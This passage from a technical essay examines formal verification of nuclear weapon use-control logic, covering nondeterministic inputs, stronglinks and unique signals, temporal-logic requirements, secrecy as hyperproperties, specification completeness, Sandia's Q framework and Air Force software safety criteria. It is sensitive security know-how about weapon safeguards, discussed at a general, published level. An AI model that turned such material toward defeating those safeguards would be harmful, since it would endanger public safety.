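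Searching the model cannot test whether the list includes every input the controller can receive. Suppose a failing battery puts half the usual voltage on the consent line. If the circuit always treats this as consent, or always ignores it, the list still covers the event. But if one part of the circuit treats it as consent and another does not, the controller has received an input that is not on the list, and the proof does not cover what happens next.

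### Any symbol at any step

Engineers can make an input nondeterministic, meaning it may take any listed value at any step. The search then follows every possibility, so engineers do not have to predict which symbols will arrive or in what order. The resulting proof covers both an operator who enters the same code 40 times and a damaged cable that produces nonsense. Heitmeyer and colleagues modeled the surroundings of the Weapons Control Panel this way. Their model allows many sequences of input events, but the software's response to each event is fixed.

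A nondeterministic input, unlike a random one, has no probabilities attached. In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Spray and Cooper (1993) warn against assuming that equipment damaged in an accident behaves randomly. The layout of a circuit board, the order of the wires in a cable and the design of the software make some faulty signals more likely than others, and nobody can work out these biases in advance. A proof with nondeterministic inputs does not depend on these biases, because it holds for both likely and unlikely sequences.

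However, engineers often restrict the inputs. The Weapons Control Panel has a dial with the positions off, monitor and operate. The model lets it move only between neighboring positions, because nobody can turn it from off to operate without passing monitor. The software may still receive off followed directly by operate. If a program read such a dial ten times a second, an operator could turn it past monitor between two readings.

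Pakonen's catalogue of faults in industrial control logic contains a similar case. The logic should have started an action when a measured value fell below 10. It failed to do so when the value dropped from above 10 to below 8 within one processing cycle, the short interval in which a controller reads its inputs and updates its outputs. Pakonen considers such a drop highly unlikely in the original setting, but a model that allowed only gradual changes would have missed the fault.

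Allowing impossible inputs can cause false alarms, but leaving out a possible input is worse, because the search may produce a proof that does not hold for the real device. For a requirement that something never happen, it is safer to start by allowing every input and add a restriction only when something physical enforces it.

### Two switches at the same instant

A common restriction, which Heitmeyer and colleagues call the One Input Assumption, is that exactly one input changes at each transition. If two inputs change simultaneously, the model processes them one at a time, in either order. This leaves far fewer changes to check. The Weapons Control Panel model has 74 inputs, about half of them yes/no. If all 74 were yes/no, the assumption would leave 74 possible changes at each step instead of about 1.9 × 10²².

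The assumption is harmless if the real system also handles changes one at a time, or if handling two together always gives the same result as handling them one after the other in some order. But many industrial controllers read all their inputs at the start of each cycle, so two changes that happen within one cycle arrive together.

Two of Pakonen's examples involve interlocks, which are pieces of logic that block one action while another is in effect. In the first, each of several redundant channels has a switch that disconnects it. Turning the switch also sends a signal that prevents anyone from disconnecting the other channels, but this signal takes one cycle to arrive. With two channels, there are three cases:

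- If switch 1 turns first, channel 1 disconnects and its signal then blocks channel 2.
- If switch 2 turns first, channel 2 disconnects and its signal then blocks channel 1.
- If both switches turn in the same cycle, neither signal has arrived yet, so both channels disconnect.

A model with the One Input Assumption contains only the first two cases, so a search of it would cover both orders and still miss this failure.

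The second interlock should have let operators disconnect only one of three subsystems at a time, for testing or maintenance. In the counterexample, an operator disconnects the first subsystem. Switch 2 then goes on in the same cycle that switch 1 goes off, and switch 3 later replaces switch 2 in the same way. The logic never registers more than one active switch, so it allows each step, and all three subsystems end up disconnected. The fault depends on two switches changing in the same cycle, because if only one could change at a time, each handover would include a moment when two switches were on or none was.

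A model checker may still find a fault when the model rules out only the most obvious coincidence that would trigger it. In another example, the model assumed that operators could not switch on the commands for two control modes at exactly the same time, but NuSMV still found a way to activate both modes. A limit signal had turned mode A off while the command for A was still on. When the limit signal ended in the same cycle that an operator selected mode B, both modes became active.

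People turning switches by hand will rarely produce such coincidences. A single damaged cable could do so more easily, because it can change several signals at once.

### Timing

If the logic contains timers, the alphabet also needs a symbol for the passage of time, often called a tick. Pakonen found a timing fault in logic made of only two function blocks. The logic should switch on an output when a condition becomes true and switch it off after a minute, or sooner if the condition ends. If the condition is true for an instant and then becomes true again permanently exactly one minute later, the timer misses the second start and the output stays off from then on.

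A tester would have to choose that exact interval to see the failure. If the condition can change at any tick, the model includes every interval, including this one. The length of the tick is another assumption, though, because the model cannot represent a signal that starts and ends between two ticks.

### Hardware that sorts its inputs

Designers can make a list of inputs accurate by adding hardware that turns any physical input into one of a few symbols. The simplest example is a two-position switch. A comparator circuit reduces a continuous range of voltages to a 0 or a 1 by checking whether the voltage is above a fixed level.

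Stronglinks, safety switches that respond only to a unique signal, use a more elaborate version of this idea. Sandia Lab News (2013) likens a weapon's firing system to a vault whose doors open when each stronglink receives its own signal. Each signal consists of two types of event, which Spray and Cooper label A and B, in a fixed order called the pattern. A mechanism called the discriminator checks the events as they arrive.

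Spray and Cooper classify every physical input by how the discriminator responds to it. An input is an event if it moves the discriminator forward at some points in the pattern and locks it at others. Any input that does neither is a "non-event" and leaves the discriminator unchanged. This makes the list of inputs complete without a catalogue of everything that might happen in a crash. A pulse that is too long, too weak or from the wrong source still counts as event A, event B or a non-event. The difficulty is instead that the discriminator must classify the same kind of pulse the same way throughout the sequence, even in a fire.

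The discriminator must also receive only one event at a time, a condition that Heitmeyer and colleagues had to assume but that designers can enforce here. A single wire cannot carry two separate pulses at once or change their order. Digital links do not guarantee this, because one message can contain several events and equipment along the way may store or reorder them. Spray and Cooper therefore require designers to send each event separately.

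With these rules, nobody has to predict how the equipment between the operator's controls and the stronglink will behave in an accident. A model can replace all of that equipment with a nondeterministic input that produces A, B or a non-event at every step. Spray and Cooper consider this a major benefit, because it would be impractical to design and test all the equipment to behave predictably in accidents.

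### A lock that allows one try

Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, compare a stronglink to a combination lock. Most stronglinks allow only one try. After a wrong event the mechanism locks, and further inputs cannot advance or reset it. Stronglinks were still mechanical in 1998 because mechanical devices behave predictably.

A hypothetical lock of this kind, with a pattern of 32 events, has to store only how many correct events it has received, from 0 to 32, or that it has locked, which makes 34 states. With two types of event, there are 68 transitions to check, plus 34 for non-events, which change nothing. Checking these 102 transitions can prove that only the right pattern opens the lock, although there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of 32 events.

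An exhaustive search can prove that only the right pattern of inputs opens the lock, but not that an accident will never produce that pattern. A nondeterministic input can take any listed value at each step, including the right one every time, so the search always finds a path that opens the lock.

How likely an accident is to follow that path must be estimated separately, by analyzing the pattern and how accidents behave. Plummer and Greenwood put the odds that a natural source will produce a unique signal at far less than one in a million. Since accidents may be biased, Spray and Cooper aimed to ensure, "through design, not through assumptions", that a random source would be the worst case for the patterns.

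The estimate also applies only to accidents. A person who knows the pattern could produce it deliberately, which use control is meant to prevent.

### The bit-string experiment

Ruthruff and colleagues designed their experiment on bit-string circuits with stronglinks and password checks in mind. They produced the circuits, for strings of up to 64 bits, with genetic programming, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection. This could produce perfect circuits for short strings, but it left rare errors in circuits for long strings, which gave the team flaws that nobody had planted by hand. NuSMV caught every flawed circuit, while 1,000 random tests on each flawed 32-bit circuit found no errors.

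Ruthruff and colleagues give the error rate only as less than 1%. At a rate of 1%, the tests would have hit about ten wrong strings per circuit, so the real rate must have been much lower. Suppose a circuit accepts 1,000 wrong strings out of 2³². The probability that 1,000 random tests find at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/2³²)^1,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02%. A tester would need about three million tests for an even chance.

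However, random testing is a weak alternative here. A tester who knew the correct string could start with the 528 strings that differ from it in one or two bits. These tests would immediately reveal a circuit that ignored one of the bits.

NuSMV did not have to try the strings one by one either, because a symbolic tool can work out a formula for the whole set of strings that a circuit accepts. The circuits receive all their bits together, so unlike the invented lock, they have no series of states to follow. If a circuit accepts a single 32-bit string, the binary decision diagram for the accepted set needs only 32 nodes, one for each bit, because any wrong bit leads straight to "not in the set". Deriving the formula from the circuit can still be hard, and no known method is fast for every circuit. Ruthruff and colleagues note that their circuits pass signals only forward, as many neural networks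 do, and that this limits the circuits to simple problems.

Even a partial proof can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a tool proves that a 64-bit circuit rejects every string in which any of ten particular bits is wrong. Testers can then hold those ten bits at their correct values and vary only the other 54, which reduces the number of strings by a factor of 1,024. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take about 570 years instead of 585,000. If the tool can prove the same for all 64 bits, only the correct string is left to test.

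## The form of the requirement "never arm unless authorized"

The search of the toy controller checked that the authorization bit is 1 whenever the mode is Armed. This is one way to state "never arm unless authorized" exactly, but not the best one. The requirement is hard to formalize because "authorized" has several meanings, and a formula about a machine's inputs and states cannot express all of them.

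### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divides the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The controller never arms without a valid code" is a safety property, while "the controller eventually arms" is a liveness property.

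Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both terms exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property P is the set of acceptable runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

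By definition, nothing that happens later can undo a violation of a safety property, so every violation has a finite counterexample. If the toy controller arms without a good code, the inputs up to that moment are enough to show the violation.

A finite run cannot disprove a liveness property, because a controller that has not armed after a million steps might still arm at the next one. A counterexample therefore has to be infinite, but for a finite system a model checker can display one as a path that leads into a loop. The toy controller violates "eventually arms" if it stays in Safe while someone sends consent forever. This is correct behavior because nobody has entered a code, so a useful liveness requirement also needs assumptions about which inputs arrive.

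### The operators needed

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over the course of a run. The requirement on the toy controller needs only two of the operators that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, defines:

- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p W q ("weak until") means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

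The ordinary "until" also requires q to happen eventually. This matters for use control because the Department of Defense defines a permissive action link as a device that blocks arming until someone enters a code. With the ordinary "until", a device could meet this definition only if someone was certain to enter the code eventually. With the weak version, the definition becomes the safety property "not Armed W good code".

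That formula is still too weak for a controller that people can reset. After the first good code arrives, the formula no longer restricts arming, so the controller could reset and then arm again without a new code.

### Two formulas for the toy controller

The condition from the earlier search, which can be called the bit requirement, is

G (Armed → bit = 1)

where the arrow means "if, then". The alternative, the code requirement, is that whenever the controller is Armed, a good code has arrived since the last reset, or since the start if there has been no reset:

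(not Armed W good code) and G (reset → (not Armed W good code))

The controller's state does not record which inputs have arrived, so a search that examines one state at a time cannot check the code requirement directly. The usual solution is to add a history variable, h, which records the past, to the model but not to the device. A good code sets h to 1, a reset sets it to 0, and nothing else changes it. The code requirement then becomes G (Armed → h = 1), which is an ordinary invariant. Lamport (2024) notes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that adding variables in this way can turn any safety property into an invariant.

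Adding h doubles the number of possible states from eight to 16, and the search reaches five of them. Four are the states reached earlier, with h = 1 in Enabled and Armed and h = 0 in Safe and Locked. The fifth is Locked with h = 1, because a good code that arrives after the controller has locked changes only h. The only reachable Armed state has h = 1, so the toy controller meets the code requirement.

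Suppose a programming error makes the controller treat a bad code in Safe like a good one, so that it moves to Enabled and sets the bit to 1. Anyone can then arm the device with any code. The bit requirement still holds, because the controller reaches only Safe/0, Enabled/1 and Armed/1. This requirement only compares the mode with the bit, so it can hold even when the controller has set the bit wrongly. The code requirement fails after two inputs, a bad code followed by consent.

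A controller can also meet the code requirement but fail the bit requirement, if it arms only after a good code but never sets the bit. This is harmless unless another part of the system relies on the bit. The code requirement is therefore the better version of "never arm unless authorized", because it tests the controller against the input it received from outside.

### Three meanings of "authorized"

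In the bit requirement, "authorized" means that there is a record in memory, and in the code requirement it means that a valid code has arrived. In ordinary language, it means that the person entitled to decide has made a lawful decision. The Department of Defense uses the word in roughly this sense. Its standards call for measures to prevent deliberate arming except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority".

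Records in memory are the easiest to check, though also the easiest to get wrong. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of an access control policy that requires every operation to be consistent with its requester's rights. In the policy's formula, those rights come from a table that the system stores. If someone has corrupted the table, the system can satisfy the policy and still give the wrong person access.

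A valid code can also be present without a lawful decision, as when a thief steals the code, and a crew that receives a garbled message may lack the code even though the decision was made. Even an order from the right person may be unlawful, and deciding whether it is takes legal judgment, which a code check does not perform. The Congressional Research Service states that military advisers must transmit and implement the President's order to use nuclear weapons. But Brookings (2020) notes that the articles of military law that oblige servicemembers to obey refer to lawful orders. Insinna (2017), in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*, reported that General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, would offer the President alternatives to an illegal nuclear order.

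No formula about the controller can express this meaning of "authorized". Suppose a thief enters the same code and gives consent at the same moments as a crew acting on a lawful order. The controller receives identical inputs and passes through identical states in both runs, so any formula over those inputs and states is true of both or false of both. A second code or a fingerprint reader would make the thief's task harder, but the controller would still receive only signals. Whether a valid code reflects a lawful decision depends on who holds the codes and how they behave, so guards and procedures have to cover that part of use control.

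### A device that never arms

A controller that ignores every input, and so never arms, satisfies both the bit requirement and the code requirement. Each begins "if Armed", and such a statement is true when the condition never occurs, which logicians call vacuous truth. Other safety properties have the same problem because, as Alpern and Schneider observe, a safety property can never require that something eventually happens.

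The "always" half of the requirement therefore needs its own check that Armed is reachable. An engineer can have the model checker try to prove that the controller never arms, and expect the proof to fail. For the toy controller, the counterexample is a good code followed by consent, which is the sequence that should arm it. *Q* (Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) describes a Sandia tool that converts counterexamples into test cases for engineers' own diagrams, where the engineers could replay such a sequence.

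It is easy to write a reachability check that is vacuous as well. Pollard and colleagues illustrate their notation with a coffee maker that should eventually dispense coffee if someone has inserted a coin. Their formula is

coin → EF (state = ready)

where EF means that at least one possible future includes such a state. The machine starts in the ready state, and in this logic the future includes the present, so the formula is true before anyone has bought coffee. A machine that took the coin and never brewed anything would satisfy it too. The formula is only a teaching example, but a check for Armed could contain the same mistake if the model started in the wrong state.

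Reachability is also much weaker than "always", since it requires only one successful path. In the toy controller, a single mistyped code in Safe leads to Locked, and after that no input can arm the device. A more demanding requirement is that whenever consent arrives in Enabled, the next state is Armed. This requirement is a safety property that an ordinary search can check, because its deadline means that any failure occurs at a definite step. But a controller that never reaches Enabled satisfies it vacuously, so engineers still need the reachability check.

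Even a perfect result for the logic would not show that a weapon works. The Department of Defense defines reliability as the probability that a weapon performs as its design or military requirements intend. It expects high reliability only in normal environments, whereas the weapon must remain safe in fires and crashes too. A model can show that the Armed state is reachable, but it doesn't include how often a battery is dead or a switch sticks. If ten parts must all work, and each works 99.9% of the time independently, at least one will fail in about one use in 100. That is the entire failure rate allowed by the relaxed reliability goal of the 1950s. Engineers have to estimate such rates from evidence about the hardware.

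### Keeping the code secret

The code requirement is of little use if a thief can find out the code, and secrecy is a different kind of requirement. Suppose a controller takes slightly longer to reject a code if the first digit is right. To detect the leak, someone has to compare runs and find that the same wrong guess takes longer with one stored code than with another. A single run can't reveal it, because a rejection after three milliseconds is neither good nor bad in itself.

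Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on a whole set of runs hyperproperties, whereas safety and liveness properties apply to each run separately. The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) uses a version in which any runs with identical inputs, except possibly for secrets, must look the same to an observer.

No code lock can meet this standard, because whether a guess opens the lock depends on the stored code, and even a refusal reveals that the guess was wrong. The requirement has to permit this leak and forbid all others. If two stored codes lead to the same acceptances and refusals for the same inputs, everything else an observer can detect, including timing, must also be the same.

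Model checkers can still verify such a requirement exhaustively. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the standard method, self-composition, which puts two copies of the system into one model. For the lock, each copy would have its own stored code and both would receive the same guesses. The model checker then searches for a reachable pair of states in which the copies have given the same answers but an observer could tell them apart. This turns a comparison of runs into an ordinary safety check, though a system with 10²⁰ states can have up to 10⁴⁰ pairs. Some hyperproperties are harder to check because they require that for every run there exists another run of a certain kind. Finkbeiner reports that model checking remains possible in principle for any finite system, but each switch between "for every run" and "there exists a run" exponentially increases the computing resources needed.

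Hyperproperties also complicate refinement, in which a detailed design is proved to do only what a more abstract one allows. Refinement preserves safety properties because it can remove runs but cannot add any that the abstract design forbids. Clarkson and Schneider show that it can destroy secrecy. Suppose a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they don't reveal it. A design that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, but it reveals the secret. The lock's timing requirement does not have this weakness, because it forbids certain pairs of runs, and removing runs cannot create a forbidden pair.

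If the specification permits arming without requiring it, a device that never arms is a valid refinement, so engineers need to check again, on the detailed design, that Armed is reachable. In 2019, Armstrong and colleagues at Sandia still listed liveness and hyperproperties as research interests.

### Guessing the code

Resistance to guessing is a matter of probability. Suppose the toy controller uses random six-digit codes and locks after one bad code. A thief who guesses has a one in a million chance of being right. The model checker cannot calculate this figure, because nondeterministic inputs have no probabilities.

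The code requirement doesn't limit the number of guesses either. Suppose a fault lets reset move the controller from Locked back to Safe. The controller still arms only after a good code, so it meets the code requirement. But a thief can now alternate guesses and resets, and at one guess per second could try all million codes in less than 12 days.

Checking a further safety property, that the controller never leaves Locked, would expose this fault after two inputs, a bad code and a reset. If the property holds, the search proves that a thief gets only one wrong guess. The chance that the first guess is right still depends on how people chose the code, and is much higher than one in a million if they used a birthday.

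## What a complete specification is and how weapon designers work towards one

The argument's fourth premise is that the specification of use-control logic is complete. "Complete" can mean at least three things:

- Every input has a defined response in every state.
- The listed requirements rule out every harmful behavior.
- The wording matches what its authors intended.

A program can check whether every input has a defined response. It can also find some gaps in a list of requirements, but it cannot find harms that the model has no way to represent. Only people can judge whether the wording of the requirements matches the intention.

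### A response to every input

The toy controller has four modes and four inputs, which makes 16 combinations. Its description gives explicit rules for five of them, and the default that nothing changes covers the other 11. With this default, the controller passes any automatic check for missing responses, even though nobody may have considered whether doing nothing is right in each of those 11 cases. For example, a bad code locks the controller when it is in Safe mode but does nothing in Enabled mode, so someone who enters a good code and then a bad one can still arm the device. A designer might accept this because a good code has already arrived, or might want a bad code to lock the controller in every mode.

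Heitmeyer and colleagues used a table-based notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction) for the Weapons Control Panel. One kind of table, a condition table, lists when a variable takes each value. The panel's test-mode light, for example, has this table:

| Light | Condition |
|---|---|
| On | The lamp-check switch is up |
| Off | The switch is down and the panel is not in test mode |
| Flashing | The switch is down and the panel is in test mode |

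A tool checks that at least one condition is always true and that no two can be true together. This table passes because each of the four combinations of switch position and test mode fits exactly one row. Without the last row, the table would not define what the light does when the switch is down in test mode. If the last condition were only "the panel is in test mode", the table would require the light to be both on and flashing whenever the switch was up in test mode.

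Variables that depend on past events need a different kind of table, which lists the events that change them. The tool checks only that no two events in this table conflict. If none of them occurs, the variable keeps its value, as in the toy controller's default. This is usually right, because most events should not change most variables, but the tool cannot tell whether the specification's author left an event out on purpose or forgot it. This limitation matters for the Weapons Control Panel, where the 34 of 87 outputs that depend on past events account for most of the specification's complexity.

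Time is also easy to overlook. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues proposed in 1991 that a specification should define what happens in each state if no input arrives for a given period. The toy controller would not meet this requirement. After a good code, it stays in Enabled until someone gives consent or resets it, even if that takes a week. Checking all 16 combinations would not reveal this omission, because none of the four inputs represents the passage of time.

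### What the checks found in real specifications

The contractor's document for the Weapons Control Panel was a demanding test for these tools because it defined most outputs and internal variables with exact assignment statements. Heitmeyer and colleagues note that the requirements for most practical systems, by contrast, consist largely of prose. The tools still found a few missing cases and errors in how the document defined and used variables. Nine inputs affected nothing, and one output had no definition. Nearly all the errors came from the original document, not from the translation into SCR.

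The document also left out most of the variables' initial values, which a model checker needs. The researchers found some in another document from the contractor and chose reasonable values for the rest. They could not correct every error, because they were not experts on the system. A tool can detect that an output has no definition, but someone who knows the equipment has to supply one.

Automatic checks can also find errors that careful readers miss. In a revised version of the requirements for the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft, the same checker found 17 missing cases and 57 places where the tables allowed more than one result, all in a few minutes. Two independent review teams had overlooked all of them, even though the table format was meant to make such errors obvious.

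### Requirements that rule out every harm

The Weapons Control Panel document listed six safety requirements. A program cannot determine whether that list is complete, because the answer depends on what could injure someone or damage a weapon, but it can measure how tightly the existing requirements constrain the design. One method, called mutation coverage, is to change the design slightly and check whether any requirement fails.

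In the toy controller, each of the 16 combinations leads to one of four reachable states. Redirecting one combination at a time to each of the other three states produces 48 altered controllers. The table below shows how many still satisfy the requirements. Each row adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement added | Altered controllers that still pass |
|---|---|
| Whenever the controller is Armed, a good code has arrived since the last reset | 32 |
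| Some sequence of inputs reaches Armed | 27 |
| The controller never leaves Locked | 21 |
| The controller enters Armed only when consent arrives | 18 |

The first three requirements come from the earlier discussion of "never arm unless authorized". Twenty-one altered controllers meet all of them, but three of those 21 can arm without consent. In one, a good code takes the controller straight from Safe to Armed. None of the first three requirements makes consent a condition for arming, which is easy to miss because the original design does. The fourth requirement corrects this omission.

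Someone still has to judge the 18 altered controllers that pass all four requirements, because a tool can list how they differ from the original but cannot determine which differences matter. One stays in Safe after a bad code, so a thief could guess as often as they liked. Another locks when someone gives consent too early, which could keep an authorized crew from using the weapon. A third locks when a bad code arrives in Enabled, which may improve on the original.

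This method also cannot reveal a harm that the model leaves out. For example, if the model omits response times, no change to its transitions will show that the specification must forbid leaking the code through timing.

### Matching what people meant

People usually care about physical events, but software deals only with signals. The four-variable model, which the computer scientist David Parnas helped develop, separates the two. For the requirement about the launcher's vent valve, the four variables are:

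- the actual difference in pressure between the weapon and the launcher
- the readings that the software receives from the pressure sensors
- the signal that the software sends to the valve
- whether the valve is actually open

The valve is meant to open only at a safe pressure. The formula that Heitmeyer and colleagues checked includes only the signal and the sensor readings, and one safe reading is enough to satisfy it. If one sensor is stuck at a safe value, the formula is true at any pressure. The formula therefore matches the intention only if the sensors are accurate enough, which no check of the software can establish.

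Someone who knows the system also has to confirm what the words and symbols mean. The Weapons Control Panel has 20 variables called latches, which become true under one condition and stay true until another condition ends. The researchers had to work out from the contractor's statements when each latch should change, and two safety engineers familiar with the panel confirmed their interpretation.

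Engineers can also describe the same behavior both as step-by-step rules and as requirements that the rules must satisfy. If a model checker finds a conflict between the two descriptions, at least one is wrong. Heitmeyer and colleagues cite a hardware project in which this comparison exposed errors in both the design and the requirements. The comparison cannot detect a misunderstanding that affects both descriptions in the same way.

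Sometimes the intention itself is imprecise. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires use-control features that allow "timely authorized use" while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. An engineer cannot turn this into a formula without knowing how many seconds count as timely and how long a delay must last. Some of the department's requirements are in a classified attachment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attachment supplies these figures.

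### From a Word document to C code

Even if a specification is complete, engineers still have to show that the software follows it. Sandia's Q Framework connects the two. As Pollard and colleagues describe it, the process is as follows:

1. System designers write the requirements in Word, with diagrams in Visio. Each requirement has its own identifier.
2. Engineers draw the required behavior as charts in Stateflow, a commercial tool for designing state machines, and write the software in the programming language C.
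3. Analysts write the requirements again as formulas in temporal logic and label each formula with the identifier of its requirement.
4. Sandia's tools combine the charts into one state machine. From this they generate a model for NuSMV and a set of contracts for the C code.
5. NuSMV checks the formulas against the model. Engineers can replay any counterexample on the Stateflow chart.
6. Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs, uses automatic provers to try to show that the code satisfies its contracts.
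7. Scripts collect the results and report the status of each requirement in the original Word document.

People write the documents, charts and formulas by hand, so the meaning of a requirement is most likely to get lost at this stage. The charts and formulas provide some protection because they describe the same behavior in two ways. Software engineers may also notice gaps in the requirements when they try to write the code.

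A contract states what a function may assume when it starts and what must be true when it finishes. A contract for the toy controller might state that if a good code arrives while the mode is Safe and the bit is 0, the mode is Enabled and the bit is 1 when the function returns. Each function's contract also states that the listed behaviors are the only ones, so the proof would fail if a programmer added an undocumented response.

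If the code satisfies all its contracts, it refines the chart, so any "never" requirement that NuSMV has proved for the chart also holds for the code.

A C program takes many small steps for each transition in the chart, which complicates the definition of refinement. Suppose a function first changes the mode to Enabled and then sets the bit to 1. Between these steps, the memory contains Enabled/0, a state that the chart never reaches. Sandia's definition permits such intermediate steps as long as they are unobservable. If another part of the program could interrupt the function and read the mode at that moment, the step would be observable.

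Hardware inputs cause a similar difficulty, because a sensor's value can change while a function is running. The value in memory when the function ends may then differ from the one the function read. Q therefore adds ghost variables, which record what the function read. They exist only for the proof, like the history variable that recorded whether the toy controller had received a good code.

The contracts apply only to functions that finish. A function that runs forever never reaches the point where its final condition must be true, so it cannot violate that condition. Showing that a device will always respond to a proper order therefore requires evidence beyond the contracts.

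### Restrictions and trusted assumptions

Frama-C can do these proofs largely automatically because the code must follow strict rules. The code's structure must closely match the Stateflow chart, each part may change only certain variables, and any hardware access must be in separate functions.

The programming language can also leave behavior undefined. Pollard and colleagues describe a program that adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "foo" and the other "bar". The C standard does not fix which function runs first, so two correct compilers can produce programs that print the words in different orders. Q removes this ambiguity by converting the code into Clight, a simplified version of C that fixes the order of such steps and the size of integers. It then converts the Clight code back into ordinary C for analysis.

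The functions that access hardware have contracts too, but Frama-C accepts these without proof. For example, the contract for a function that checks a code might state that it returns "yes" only for the right code. If a hardware fault makes it return "yes" for a wrong code, all the proofs still succeed and the controller can arm without authorization. Pollard and colleagues acknowledge that these contracts could introduce errors.

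Sandia checks some of the hardware separately. According to Morris Wright and colleagues, its engineers compare a processor's design with a specification of everything the processor may do, and much of the work is making that specification complete and free of bugs. For other circuits in the controllers, engineers were still translating the specification by hand in 2023. The compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the machine instructions it produces match the C code, but the proof does not cover the linker, which joins the pieces of a program, or the standard C library.

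Combining several parallel charts into one state machine can also cause state explosion, because the combined machine needs a state for every combination of the charts' states. Pollard and colleagues report that this is often a problem even for small models with more than two or three parallel parts, and that the resulting files can take up many gigabytes.

One solution is to give NuSMV the separate charts and let it combine them, which at least keeps the files small. Another is to check each chart on its own, using assumptions about the others. For example, analysts could check the arming chart assuming that the message "authorized" arrives only after a good code, then prove that the sending chart behaves this way. Analysts have to divide the system and list these assumptions by hand. If they forget a message that one chart can send, the check of the receiving chart will not cover what happens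 when the message arrives.

These restrictions explain what Morris Wright and colleagues mean when they call arbitrary verification of an arbitrary design "doomed to failure". They argue that verification depends on how clear the design is, and they want rules for verifiable designs that they can give to software teams. Use-control logic has few states and a complete specification both because its task is simple and because Sandia limits how engineers write the code. Without those limits, programmers could perform the same task with code too tangled for any tool to analyze. Sandia has about ten people working with the designers and programmers of one embedded system.

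### The Air Force's rules

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies similar discipline to software in the Air Force's own nuclear weapon systems, such as the aircraft that carry the bombs. It generally exempts software that the Department of Energy made and qualified for its own equipment, so it probably does not govern most of the controllers Sandia verifies.

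The manual requires developers to ensure that safety requirements are "complete, consistent, correct, verifiable, and traceable". Traceability is the easiest of these to check. Every detailed requirement must come from a higher-level one, and every higher-level one must lead to at least one detailed requirement. Checking this reveals requirements that someone dropped along the way, but not requirements that were never in the top level.

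For the most critical software, a separate organization must verify that the system performs authorized functions only when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". It writes its own verification requirements and does not show them to the developers. It also looks for sabotage. The developers may not hire its former members for the same program for at least three years. This separation reduces the chance that both groups make the same mistake, although they start from the same top-level requirements.

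Several of the manual's rules also make software easier to verify:

- The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal, such as the one for arming, may have no other purpose. Engineers can therefore analyze them with fewer variables.
- Software may not request more memory after it has started, so the amount of memory it can use is fixed in advance.
- Software may not change its own instructions, so the code that engineers verify is the code that runs.
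- The bit patterns for stored states must differ enough that flipping two bits never turns one valid state into another. In the toy controller, a single flipped bit could change Safe into Enabled if the two modes had neighboring patterns.

In one case the manual accepts exhaustive testing as proof. Some memory chips move data around so that no part wears out early, which makes it harder to verify where the data are. The Air Force prohibits moving data that can affect critical signals in this way unless developers test every possible combination of software address and physical location in the chip.

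The manual otherwise relies more on running the software than Sandia does. It says that tests and demonstrations are more likely than analysis to reveal abnormal behavior, particularly in complex systems, and it does not allow evaluators to rely on models alone. It does not mention formal methods. The two approaches are partly compatible, because running the real software is one way to check a model's accuracy. But no practical number of tests could establish the "nothing else" that the manual requires.

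The manual is overdue for an update. The Pentagon's Inspector General recommended clearer rules for independent verification after reviewing aircraft that carry the B61-12 bomb, according to Defense Mirror's *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification*. The manual also quotes an older version of four safety and security standards, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* describes as updated. In June 2025, more than 80 experts met for three days to rewrite the manual, and a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) gives the expected publication date as later that year. In July 2026, the public version was still the 2020 manual with changes from 2022, and no newer one seems to have appeared since.

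There is also no public sign of what the new version will require of machine learning, which the current manual does not mention. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, Segura reports only that the Air Force wants its policies to keep up with emerging technology. The existing rules would be hard for a neural network to meet. Under them, data files and external parameters count as software, and so would the numbers that a network learns in training. Developers must also trace each requirement down to the smallest unit of the software, typically a single function, but no single number in a trained network corresponds to a requirement.

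### Software without a full specification

One objection to the fourth premise is that most software has no full specification, so a proof that depends on one would rarely be possible. The Weapons Control Panel supports this objection, since its specification was unusually precise but still left inputs unused and an output undefined. The experience of Morris Wright and colleagues supports it too. They have found that specifications for complex systems are more likely than not to contain deadlocks, in which parts wait for each other forever, or errors that depend on the order of events. In 2023, they still listed tools for checking a specification's internal consistency among their research needs.

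However, proving that something never happens does not require a full specification. To prove that a controller never arms without a good code, engineers need an exact statement of that requirement and an accurate model of everything that can affect arming, but they do not have to specify the color of a warning light. The requirements therefore have to be complete only for the outcomes that matter most. At the highest level, use control has only two such outcomes, unauthorized use and the denial of authorized use.

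Turning even two outcomes into exact requirements is difficult. The toy controller has only four modes, yet three reasonable requirements allowed it to arm without consent. Designers can reduce this danger by choosing a cautious default. If the toy controller locked whenever it received an input that no rule mentioned, a forgotten case could not lead to arming. But it would also lock if a nervous operator entered the right code twice, so this default strengthens "never" but weakens "always".

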